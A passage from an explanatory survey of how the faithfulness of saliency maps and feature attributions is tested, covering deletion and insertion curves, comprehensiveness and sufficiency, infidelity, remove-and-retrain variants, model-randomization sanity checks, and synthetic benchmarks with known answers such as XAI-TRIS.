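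Averaging doesn't settle the order of equally important features, because two finite averages are almost never exactly equal. Caraker and colleagues therefore report a tie when the gap between two averages is not statistically significant. This loses the order within a group of correlated features, but that order would have changed with the next training run anyway.

The larger drawback is that the averaged scores no longer describe the model in use. If that model uses only the left thermometer, a fault in the right one is harmless and a fault in the left one is serious, but the averaged scores rank the two thermometers equally. Caraker and colleagues accept this, and suggest that anyone debugging a deployed model should report its own SHAP scores next to the average, with a warning about instability. Equal scores for two nearly interchangeable measurements are better for a scientist who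 wants to know which measurements carry information about a disease.

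## How do tests that remove or perturb features work?

If a saliency map ranks a feature highly, deleting that feature should change the model's score more than deleting a random one. Many faithfulness tests use this idea. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) breaks these tests down into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response counts as evidence for the map, and how to combine the results. Different choices can change which of two maps is judged more faithful.

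### Deleting features in order of rank

An early removal test, pixel flipping, switched the pixels of a binary image from one value to the other, starting with the highest-ranked. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended it to colour photographs:

1. Divide the image into small regions and rank them by saliency.
2. Overwrite the top region with random values and run the network again.
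3. Overwrite the next region as well, and continue down the ranking for L steps.
4. Average the drops in the model score over all steps and images.

For one image, the result is the area over the perturbation curve:

AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) · Σₖ [f(x) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], for k = 0, …, L

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k steps. With a good map, the score falls early, which gives a large area. Many researchers also run the test in reverse, deleting the lowest-ranked features first, in which case a slow fall indicates a good map.

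Samek and colleagues overwrote 15.7 per cent of each image in 100 steps, using regions of 9 × 9 pixels. LRP did best on all three image collections. With the same network, the gradient did worse than a random order on SUN397 but beat it, at least initially, on MIT Places. The network was trained on MIT Places, and Samek and colleagues suggest that its gradients were less meaningful on images unlike those.

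*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced deletion and insertion curves, which track the class probability as pixels are removed or restored across the whole image. The deletion test sets pixels to zero a few at a time, starting with the top-ranked, until none are left. It measures the area under the curve of class probability against the share of pixels deleted, so a low value is good. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy and restores the original pixels in order of rank, so a high value is good. On ResNet-50, the RISE method scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. The comparison doesn't include a random order, so it is hard to judge how good these scores are.

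*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharper maps do better on deletion and more spread-out maps do better on insertion. It recommends deletion because the first steps stay close to the original image, whereas insertion starts far from it.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, test a selected set of words R, called a rationale, with two measures:

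comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, meaning that the prediction depended on the selected words, and low sufficiency, meaning that those words support the prediction by themselves. To test a saliency map, DeYoung and colleagues take its top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words as rationales and average the results.

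Both measures need a random ranking on the same task for comparison. When a model checked claims against source texts, random words had a comprehensiveness of 0.034 and a sufficiency of 0.122. Attention weights scored about the same (0.037 and 0.122), while LIME reached 0.212 and 0.014. On a task that compares pairs of short sentences, LIME's sufficiency was 0.389, which is better than the 0.487 for random words on that task, though worse than the 0.122 for random words on the claim-checking task.

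The two measures can give opposite verdicts even when we know exactly what the model computes. Take the rationale {x₁} at the input (1, 1), with deleted features set to zero:

| Model | Score with x₁ deleted | Score with only x₁ | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(x₁ + x₂, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 (worst) | 0 (best) |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁x₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 (best) | 1 (worst) |

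The results reverse because the features are redundant in min(x₁ + x₂, 1) but work only together in x₁x₂. Selecting both features scores best on both measures for all three models, but a rationale that contains the whole input does not explain the prediction.

Redundancy and joint effects also limit what a deletion curve can show. When we delete the two features one by one, the score of min(x₁ + x₂, 1) stays at 1 after the first deletion and drops to 0 after the second, while the score of x₁x₂ drops from 1 to 0 after the first. The areas under the curves are 0.75 and 0.25, whichever feature we delete first. No map could get below 0.75 for min(x₁ + x₂, 1), so a bad deletion score can come from the model instead of the map.

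### Testing the size of the scores

The tests above use only the ranking of the features. Sensitivity-n also uses the scores. Ancona and colleagues defined it as an exact property, which nonlinear models generally rule out, so researchers measure how nearly it holds. They draw many random sets S of n features and, as *Explaining and visualizing black-box models through counterfactual paths* (2023) describes, compute Pearson's correlation between two quantities:

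Σ φᵢ over the features in S, and f(x) − f(x without S)

Faithfulness correlation is the same calculation for a set size that the user picks. Because the sets are all the same size, doubling every score or adding 100 to each one doesn't change the correlation. A map can therefore get a perfect correlation even if its scores are far from the actual drops.

Infidelity penalises such errors. For a random perturbation I, which we subtract from the input, it compares the change that the map predicts with the change that occurs:

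infidelity = average over I of (φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

A lower score is better, but the score depends on which perturbations we choose. In the earlier example, min(x₁ + x₂, 1) at (1, 1), one version of the test deletes x₁, x₂ or both with equal probability. Another adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each feature.

| Scores | Infidelity under deletion | Infidelity under noise |
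|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), from the gradient | 0.33 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5), from Integrated Gradients | 0.17 | 0.005 |
| (1/3, 1/3), the best possible under deletion | 0.11 | 0.002 |

The gradient is the worst of the three under deletion and the best under noise. This dependence on the perturbation is a general problem. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) shows that many existing methods minimise infidelity, each for its own kind of perturbation, so the choice of perturbation may determine which method scores best.

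### The off-distribution objection

A photograph with a third of its pixels blanked out is unlike anything in the training data. If the network's score drops, the cause may be the lost evidence or just the unusual input. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval patch of pixels on a plain background, which a classifier might mistake for a balloon.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large the problem can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent, but a new ResNet-50 trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. So the altered images still contained most of the information needed for classification, but the original network couldn't use it.

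Strange inputs can also raise a score. On a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, DeYoung and colleagues found an average sufficiency of −0.154 for LIME, so the model was on average more confident when given only the fragments LIME selected than when given the full passage. The missing text may have contained evidence against the answer, or the model may behave unpredictably on fragments.

Comparing a map's deletion order with a random one controls for how strange the altered inputs are only if both orders make them equally strange, and they often don't. Deleting features in the map's order may remove a single solid patch, while a random order leaves holes everywhere.

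The drop still shows how the network behaves on the altered image, but the objection is that it may not measure how much evidence the deleted pixels contained.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour.
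3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall means a better map.

They did this for 18 versions of the methods on three image collections, training five networks for each altered dataset. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking, and usually worse. These methods also did no better than an edge-detecting filter that doesn't use the network. SmoothGrad did not help either, but two variants of it did far better than random. One squares the gradients before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

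ROAR's biggest weakness is that it tests a retrained model, not the original. If the original network uses only one of two interchangeable thermometers, a faithful map highlights that one. When ROAR removes it and retrains, the new network can learn to use the other. Accuracy doesn't fall, so the faithful map scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of model and the redundancy problem, and hope that removing more and more features will expose redundancy as a sudden drop in accuracy.

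Hooker and colleagues demonstrated how much retraining matters with generated data that had 16 features, only four of which carried the signal. They ranked the features in the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, it held up until the informative features began to disappear. They see this as a success for ROAR. But in their formula all 16 features share strong noise, which a linear model can cancel by using the 12 features without signal as suppressor variables. A model that relies on those 12 gets worse without them. Retraining therefore changes what the test measures, from the features the existing model needs to the features a new model could not do without.

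### What the shape of the removed area reveals

Retraining also creates a problem. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which an object is on either the left or the right of an image. A good map highlights the object, so ROAR deletes it. A retrained network can then classify every image correctly by checking which side has the deleted region. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes this as a spurious correlation between the mask and the label.

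Rong and colleagues state the problem in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. If C is the class, M the mask and x̃ the altered image, then

I(x̃; C) = I(C; x̃ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x̃)

Retraining measures the left-hand side. The first term on the right is the quantity we want, the class information in the remaining pixels. The second is the class information in the shape of the mask. The third cancels the second only if the mask can't be read from the altered image. When every deleted pixel has the same colour, a network can read the mask from the image, so the third term is zero and the result still includes the class information from the mask.

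Rong and colleagues measured this leak on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. A network trained on the masks alone, with no pixel values, reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for a network trained on the full images. Random masks contain no information about the class, so this leak could help explain why standard methods did worse than random in the ROAR experiments.

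### Better filling-in

Rong and colleagues proposed a test called ROAD ("remove and debias"), which makes the removed pixels harder to spot. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, where each direct neighbour has a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal one 1/12. If some neighbours are missing too, it solves for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't recognise the filled-in pixels by their smoothness.

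With this filling, retraining made little difference. When top-ranked pixels were removed first, the rankings of eight saliency methods with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.15 when the removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which cut the time to test one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds. Removing top-ranked pixels first and removing bottom-ranked pixels first also gave more similar results, with a correlation of about 0.6 instead of 0. SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients was the worst of four related methods under ROAR but the best with the new filling.

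Filling in removed pixels from their neighbours can restore some of the evidence that the test was supposed to remove. Petsiuk and colleagues had already found that blurring small regions barely affected a good classifier's predictions, because it could infer the missing details from the surroundings. The problem is worst for maps that pick scattered pixels, since each pixel still has its neighbours, and smaller for maps that cover a whole object, since little is left to restore it from.

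That may be why smooth maps tend to do well. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy for Integrated Gradients didn't fall until 70 per cent of the pixels were removed. Grad-CAM, which produces smooth maps, was among the best methods, and smoothing the paper's own maps brought them to a similar level. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023; new workshop version 2026) reports that ROAR and ROAD are both persistently biased towards blurry maps. Blurring a map can't add information about the model, so a better result after blurring is a fault in the test.

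### Removing less, and at random

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the altered inputs closer to the data the network was trained on. It first fine-tunes the network on inputs with up to a fraction β of their features removed at random. Because this removal doesn't depend on the saliency maps, the network can't learn from the maps' shapes, and one round of fine-tuning is enough to test all the methods.

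During the test, they remove only a random part of the s top-ranked features and measure the loss of accuracy. The share they remove is

α⁺ = min(α, βd/s)

where α is the share they would like to remove and d is the number of features. Suppose an input has 1,000 features, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.1. The test removes 50 of the top 100 features, but only 100 of the top 500, because the network has never seen more than 100 missing.

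Zheng and colleagues checked the test itself by mixing more and more noise into a reasonable saliency map, which gave six versions with a known order of quality. The table shows the results for Grad-CAM maps of a ResNet when the tests removed top-ranked pixels. A correlation of −1 means that the test ranked the six versions correctly, and +1 means that it ranked them in reverse order.

| Test | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
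|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | 0.81 | −0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Partial random removal, no fine-tuning | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | −0.60 | −1.00 |

On CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked the noisiest maps as the best. F-Fidelity ranked the maps much more accurately, though not perfectly. All four tests ranked the maps correctly when they removed low-ranked pixels instead.

Distinguishing a map from a noisier copy of itself is easier than comparing two different methods, so these results don't guarantee a correct ranking of methods such as LIME and Integrated Gradients. The fine-tuned network may also rely on different features from the original. Partial removal can also fail to detect redundant features. In min(x₁ + x₂, 1), for example, removing a random half of the features always leaves one of the two, so the score never drops.

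Zheng and colleagues also use the test to estimate how many features matter. For an idealised model whose features fall into tiers of importance, they prove that the result rises with s until s covers the top tier, and eventually falls. If the map ranks the features correctly, the turning point gives the size of that tier.

### Models that accept missing inputs

A test doesn't need a fine-tuned stand-in if the deployed model can already handle missing features. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) trained models to do this by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a transformer pretrained to fill in masked words. They left half of each batch intact and masked a random share of the tokens, from none to all, in the other half.

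This didn't reduce accuracy on intact text for any of 16 datasets, although training took about twice as long and was sometimes unstable on artificial tasks. With every token masked, the new models did about as well as always guessing the most common class, while an ordinarily fine-tuned model did worse. Madsen and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity on masked test texts with their activity on randomly masked validation texts. They found almost no sign of off-distribution inputs, though their statistical test can't prove that there were none.

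The test now measures the drop in performance of the model that people actually use. But that model has to be trained in this way from the start, so the approach can't test an existing model as it is. Occlusion-based methods were the most faithful in this test, partly because they mask words just as the test does. One of them searches directly for the masking order that scores best on the test.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built the same property into Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. It is trained to restore randomly masked tokens, so it has learned to represent missing information. Its average benchmark performance was within about 10 per cent of that of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. However, a saliency map selects unusual patterns of tokens to mask, so it is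 still useful to check that the resulting masks are in distribution.

### Choices that change the result

Even with a suitable model, the result depends on details that papers often treat as minor, such as the replacement value. Setting a black pixel to black removes nothing, so a test that deletes with black can't detect evidence in dark areas. Petsiuk and colleagues found that every method got higher insertion scores when the starting image was blurred rather than plain. In the life expectancy experiment by Han and colleagues, switching from zeros to noise changed which methods did best.

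When features are redundant, the number removed at each step affects the result. Deleting both features of min(x₁ + x₂, 1) in one step gives an area of 0.5 under the deletion curve, while deleting them one at a time gives 0.75. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar also recompute the map after each step. Once x₁ is gone, occlusion gives x₂ a score of 1 instead of 0, so the new map shows the redundancy that the first one did not show. But the later maps explain altered inputs, so this tests the saliency method rather than the original map.

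Deletions that have equal effects on one model score can have very different effects on another. In a classifier with two classes, suppose the gap between the pre-softmax values is 6 and two successive deletions each reduce it by 3. The probability of the predicted class falls from 0.998 to 0.953 and then to 0.5. Measured by probability, the second deletion appears about ten times as important as the first, although both reduced the gap equally. Accuracy is coarser than probability because it changes only when a prediction changes.

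A test can rank features by signed score or by absolute size. Deleting features by signed score removes the evidence for a class first and leaves the evidence against it, so it can lower the model's score for that class much further. On short film reviews, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar measured how much further performance fell when they masked features in each ranking's order than when they masked features at random. In the table, 0 means the ranking did no better than random masking, and 100 means it immediately reduced the model's performance to its level on fully masked text.

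| Method | Absolute ranking | Signed ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 23.5 | −12.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.3 | 105.6 |
| Occlusion, one token at a time | 54.9 | 171.3 |

Values above 100 mean that the remaining words made the model predict the wrong label. Using signs more than doubled the results of Integrated Gradients and occlusion but made Gradient×Input worse than random.

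## What do tests with randomized models and known answers show?

Removal tests alter the input, whereas randomization tests keep the input and alter the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that if a map describes what a network has learned, destroying the learning should change the map. They did this in two ways:

- The model test replaces trained weights with random ones and computes the map again for the same image. It starts with the layer nearest the output and works down until nothing learned is left. A variant scrambles one layer at a time.
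- The label test trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels. This network can only memorise its training images, so it does no better than chance on new ones.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" applied the model test to Inception-v3, randomizing its weights in 17 blocks, and both tests to small networks that classified handwritten digits or pictures of clothes. The gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map.

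The original paper reported that guided backpropagation's map stayed the same with a completely random network. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) confirmed in *When Explanations Lie* that a bug caused this result. Adebayo and colleagues then corrected it. The map ignores the weights of the higher layers but changes when the lower layers are random. Even then, it looks a lot like the input image.

With Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of Inception-v3 had been randomized, and the ranks of the absolute scores remained correlated with the original ranks. But the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost immediately. Multiplying by the input can produce this pattern. Suppose three pixels have values (0, 1, 9), and randomization changes their gradients from (2, 3, 1) to (−4, 2, −3). Gradient×Input then changes from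 (0, 3, 9) to (0, 2, −27). The order by absolute size is the same, so the rank correlation of the absolute scores is 1, while that of the signed scores is −0.5.

A network's design can also make a saliency map outline objects without any training. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that applies one 3 × 3 filter to an image, passes the results through rectified linear units and adds up the outputs. For a given filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are switched on. These units are usually all on or all off in a uniform area, but not at an edge, so even random weights produce a map of edges.

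### Why some backpropagation rules ignore later layers

Sixt and colleagues tested more methods that change the rules of backpropagation, using VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network. Most of them, including DeconvNet, Deep Taylor Decomposition and versions of LRP that favour positive contributions, ignored the later layers. DeepLIFT did not, and neither did the common form of LRP, which matches Gradient×Input on networks of rectified linear units.

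Their explanation starts with a rule that passes only positive contributions down the network. Each layer then multiplies the scores by a matrix with no negative entries. Under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix C of rank 1, which has the form

C = cγᵀ

For any scores v from the layers above, Cv = (γᵀv) · c. The later layers can therefore change the map's size or overall sign, but not its pattern c.

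For example, suppose every layer has two units. Unit 1 passes 70 per cent of its score to unit 1 in the layer below and 30 per cent to unit 2, while unit 2 passes 40 per cent to unit 1 and 60 per cent to unit 2.

| Layers passed | All of the score starts at unit 1 | All of the score starts at unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

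If the two starting units stand for "cat" and "dog", the maps for the two classes are almost the same after five layers. Sixt and colleagues saw this on VGG-16, where one version of LRP gave nearly identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". DeepLIFT avoids the problem because its positive and negative scores influence each other. When the researchers removed that influence, DeepLIFT failed too. Guided backpropagation needs a separate explanation because it sets negative gradients to zero during the backward pass, so it is not a chain of matrix products.

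Another test compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, without changing the network. The maps were compared using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical. Methods that ignored later layers scored very close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. This is stronger evidence than the randomization test provides, because it shows that maps from the methods that ignored later layers miss differences between outputs of a working network.

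### Does a failed test mean that the map is unfaithful?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the result of a randomization test depends on the task. An image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a faithful map could highlight it for both a trained and an untrained network. Sixt and colleagues point out that common image collections show one kind of object per picture, which hides a method's failure to distinguish classes.

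Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which training should change which area is highlighted. They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to images of digits, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape, if any. They also paired small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and let only one determine the label. In their examples, both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label.

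These results show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, but not that it responds to the later layers, because training on a new task can also change the lower layers. The evidence is also limited to example maps, without similarity scores.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to how the randomization test measures similarity and how it scrambles the network. They found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did badly on this test but beat the gradient, Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients on a removal test with blurred patches.

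Part of the SSIM formula for two maps A and B is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is their covariance within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. Two unrelated noise maps have zero covariance. With variances of 0.05 and a C of 0.001, this factor is about 0.01, which the test reads as a very large change. A method that printed random noise would therefore pass easily. Gradients in deep networks of rectified linear units resemble noise, so the gradient may owe some of its success to this flaw.

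Scrambling from the top also leaves much of the network intact. If the untouched lower layers don't respond to a pixel, the scrambled layers above can't respond to it either, so a faithful map should give that pixel a score near zero before and after scrambling. Binder and colleagues scrambled VGG-16 above its twelfth layer and found that plain areas, such as a lake surface, stayed irrelevant. In ResNet-34, connections that skip over layers preserve even more. Its 1,000 class scores remained significantly correlated with the originals after they scrambled a single layer.

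Several of these researchers had helped to develop LRP, but their mathematical points don't depend on that. They are right that methods cannot be ranked by the amount of change. However, shared lower layers explain only why maps for two classes should be somewhat alike, not why they should be nearly identical. The finding that some rules ignore the later layers therefore still holds.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two fixes in *Sanity Checks Revisited*. One averages the maps over noisy copies of the input before comparing them. The other drops the similarity measure and checks whether the map becomes more complex after the whole network is randomized. Researchers still use the older test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to an image transformer and finds that the choice of measure still matters, because scrambling the classification layer lowered the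 rank correlation more steeply than Pearson's correlation.

Passing a randomization test shows only that a saliency map depends on the network. A gradient map with every sign reversed would pass whenever the original does, so checking whether a map is correct requires a case where the right answer is known.

### Shapes hidden in noise

Clark and colleagues built the XAI-TRIS benchmark from 64 × 64-pixel images. Each image contains one or two tetrominoes, shapes made of four squares, and a network sorts the images into two classes.

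| Task | What distinguishes the classes |
|---|---|
| LIN | a T near the top left or an L near the bottom right, added to the background |
| MULT | the same shapes in the same places, but multiplied with the background |
| RIGID | a T or an L, in any position and any of four orientations |
| XOR | both shapes appear, with the same sign in one class and opposite signs in the other |

In XOR, each shape is positive half the time in both classes, so no single pixel reveals the class. The benchmark still counts both shapes as important because the classes depend on them by construction.

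Every task uses three backgrounds: independent noise at each pixel, smoothed noise, and greyscale ImageNet photographs. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar. This turns the pixels just outside a shape into suppressor variables, which a network can use to estimate and cancel the noise inside the shape.

The researchers generated 40,000 images for each of the 12 combinations. They trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network on all of them, and logistic regression on the linear task. They compared 16 saliency methods with four controls that ignore the network: two edge filters, random scores and the image itself. Three measures compare the absolute scores with the known shapes:

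- Precision takes as many top-ranked pixels as there are important ones and gives the share that are correct.
- Importance mass accuracy divides the total score inside the shapes by the total score in the image.
- The earth mover's score is 1 − OT/δ. OT is the average distance that the attribution would have to move to cover the shapes evenly, and δ is the largest distance between two pixels, about 89 here.

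If 60 per cent of the attribution is in the right place and the rest has to move 10 pixels, importance mass accuracy is 0.6, but the earth mover's score is 0.96. The earth mover's score can therefore be near 1 even when a lot of the attribution is misplaced, as long as the misplaced part is close to the shape.

No method did best overall. Scores were usually lower with smoothed noise than with independent noise. On RIGID and XOR with smoothed noise, the Laplace filter, which just marks sharp changes in brightness, beat nearly all the saliency methods. Two networks that both solved a task could also produce maps of very different quality.

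The edge filter's success is weaker evidence against saliency methods than it seems, because smoothing removes sharp edges from the background and so makes the outline of the shape easy to find. Clark and colleagues warn that the shapes in RIGID stand out more than objects usually do in realistic images, because they had to strengthen the shapes until the networks reached 80 per cent accuracy. The result still shows that a map can look well placed without containing any information about the network.

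### PatternLocal: a local correction for suppressors

Gjølbye and colleagues proposed PatternLocal to keep suppressors out of maps of nonlinear models. It extends the covariance remedy for linear models to a single input x*:

1. Use LIME or a similar method to fit a linear model with weights w near x*.
2. Apply this linear model to the training examples, which gives ỹ = w·x for each one.
3. Give more weight to examples close to x*, using a weighting function Π called a kernel.
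4. Score each feature by its weighted covariance with ỹ.

In its simplest form, the score of feature j is

aⱼ = Cov_Π(xⱼ, ỹ) / (Var_Π(ỹ) + λ)

where λ stabilises the result when there are few nearby examples. The formula uses ỹ instead of the true labels because the labels would explain the task rather than the model. For images, the features can be regions instead of pixels, which reduces the number of examples needed.

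Their toy example has two signals, s₁ and s₂, and a disturbance d, all independent:

x₁ = s₁ + d

x₂ = s₂ − d

x₃ = d

The label is the sign of s₁s₂. The best classifier takes the sign of

(x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) = s₁s₂

so it uses x₃ only to cancel the disturbance. The gradient of this product is

(x₂ + x₃, x₁ − x₃, x₁ − x₂ − 2x₃) = (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂)

The suppressor x₃ has a gradient of zero only when s₁ = s₂. If s₁ and s₂ have opposite signs, its gradient is the largest of the three in magnitude. For example, with s₁ = 2, s₂ = −1 and d = 1, the input is (3, −2, 1) and the gradient is (−1, 2, 3). To make the classifier differentiable, the researchers replace the sign with a smooth function, which multiplies all three gradients by the same factor.

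PatternLocal is meant to remove x₃. If σ² is the variance of d, the covariance of x₃ with ỹ is

σ² · (w₁ − w₂ + w₃) = 0

because w₃ = w₂ − w₁. The other two scores stay in proportion to their weights, so the map becomes (−1, 2, 0).

This derivation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, as if the kernel didn't change them. That is exact only for an infinitely wide kernel. Suppose s₁, s₂ and d are normally distributed with a variance of 1, and the kernel is Gaussian. With no regularisation, and with the largest score scaled to 1, the map depends on the kernel's width:

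| Standard deviation of the kernel | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | −0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.44 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 1 | −0.33 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | −0.35 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Close to zero (same as the gradient) | −0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |

A narrow kernel keeps the explanation local but includes the suppressor again. Widening the kernel removes the suppressor by relying on relations across the whole dataset, which may not hold near x*.

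As in the earlier two-coin example, testing each feature separately for an association with the label would exclude x₁ and x₂ as well as x₃.

### How well does PatternLocal work?

On XAI-TRIS with the fully connected network, PatternLocal beat the other methods on XOR and RIGID, except on RIGID with smoothed noise, where the edge filters matched or beat it. As smoothed noise gradually replaced independent noise in XOR, the other methods got worse, while PatternLocal's results stayed stable.

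The second benchmark uses brain scans with three to five artificial lesions, which a convolutional network classifies as compact or irregular. The table shows errors, so lower is better. The distance error is how far the attribution would have to move, as a share of the largest possible distance. The misplaced share is the fraction of the attribution that falls outside the lesions.

| Method | Distance error, all scores | Misplaced share, all scores | Distance error, scores above 0.9 | Misplaced share, scores above 0.9 |
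|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |

With all scores included, PatternLocal was second worst of nine methods on both measures. Gjølbye and colleagues argue that people look mainly at the strongest regions, and when they kept only those, PatternLocal had the lowest distance error. All five gradient-based methods still had a smaller misplaced share on average, although their results varied widely between images. The results don't support the paper's conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks.

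The comparison also gave PatternLocal an advantage, because the researchers tuned the methods' settings to bring their maps as close as possible to the known answers on validation images. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, LIME had one, and the gradient and DeepLIFT had none. Users wouldn't have this advantage when explaining a real scan, because they have no known answers to tune against.

PatternLocal also needs training examples similar to the input, and a given position has to correspond to roughly the same thing in each image. This is realistic for standardised medical scans but not for ordinary photographs.

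### Building the answer into the network

A network trained on generated data may not use the intended features, but removing connections can prevent parts of the input from affecting an output. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) joined images of different classes into a grid and removed connections so that only one image could influence a given output. Any nonzero score on the other images for that output is an error, whatever the network has learned.

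The gradient, Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients pass this test automatically. The output's gradient with respect to a disconnected image is zero, so all three methods assign zero to that image. Grad-CAM can fail because it applies one weight per feature map at every position, so it can highlight activity that never reaches the output.

Rao and colleagues also noticed that researchers often compare methods at different depths, for instance Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer and gradients at the pixels. They compared all methods at the same layers, since the layer itself affects how well a map locates an object. Passing the grid test is still a modest achievement, because the test doesn't measure how a method divides credit within the connected image.

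### Can people find planted defects?

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) planted defects in image classifiers and checked whether saliency maps revealed them. The maps could expose a classifier that relied on the backgrounds of its training images, but they did not reliably identify mislabeled training images. Methods that modify backpropagation were also poor at detecting random weights in the higher layers, as the analysis by Sixt and colleagues predicts.

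In a study with 54 participants, people failed to identify defective models from the maps and relied mainly on the models' predictions. A map can therefore contain evidence of a defect without helping people find it. Poor human performance also doesn't show that the maps were unfaithful, because people may not know what a map of a defective model should look like.

### Why overlap with human annotations is a different test

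With real images, researchers often use human annotations as the known answer. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared the output of seven saliency methods with areas radiologists outlined. Grad-CAM generally located disease best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than a human benchmark. The gap between Grad-CAM and the benchmark was largest for abnormalities that were small or had complex shapes.

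Comparing saliency maps with radiologists' outlines is useful to a clinic that wants to show doctors where a disease is. It doesn't test faithfulness, because the outlines show what radiologists consider relevant, not what the network used. Suppose a network detects a collapsed lung by recognising the tube that doctors insert to treat it. A faithful map would highlight the tube and score badly, while an unfaithful map that covered the lung would score well. Low overlap can mean that the map is unfaithful, that the network uses something outside the outlines, or both.

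Saporta and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM located disease better when the network was more confident. This could be because the network relies on the right part of the image when it is confident, or because obvious abnormalities are easier for the network to detect and for Grad-CAM to locate.

### Does the network use the planted feature?

A similar objection applies to generated data, because a network with high accuracy probably uses the planted shape but may use only part of it. Clark and colleagues allow for this with importance mass accuracy, which doesn't penalise a map for leaving out some important pixels.

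None of their measures accounts for a network that uses pixels outside the shape. A map that correctly shows suppressors therefore scores lower, as in the 2021 benchmark by Wilming and colleagues. The lower scores on smoothed backgrounds could come from maps that describe the network correctly.

Better task design reduces the problem. Yona and Greenfeld paired photographs so that only one in each pair determines the label. However, their network was right just 77 per cent of the time and may have used other cues. Replacing the irrelevant photograph and checking whether the prediction changes would test this directly.

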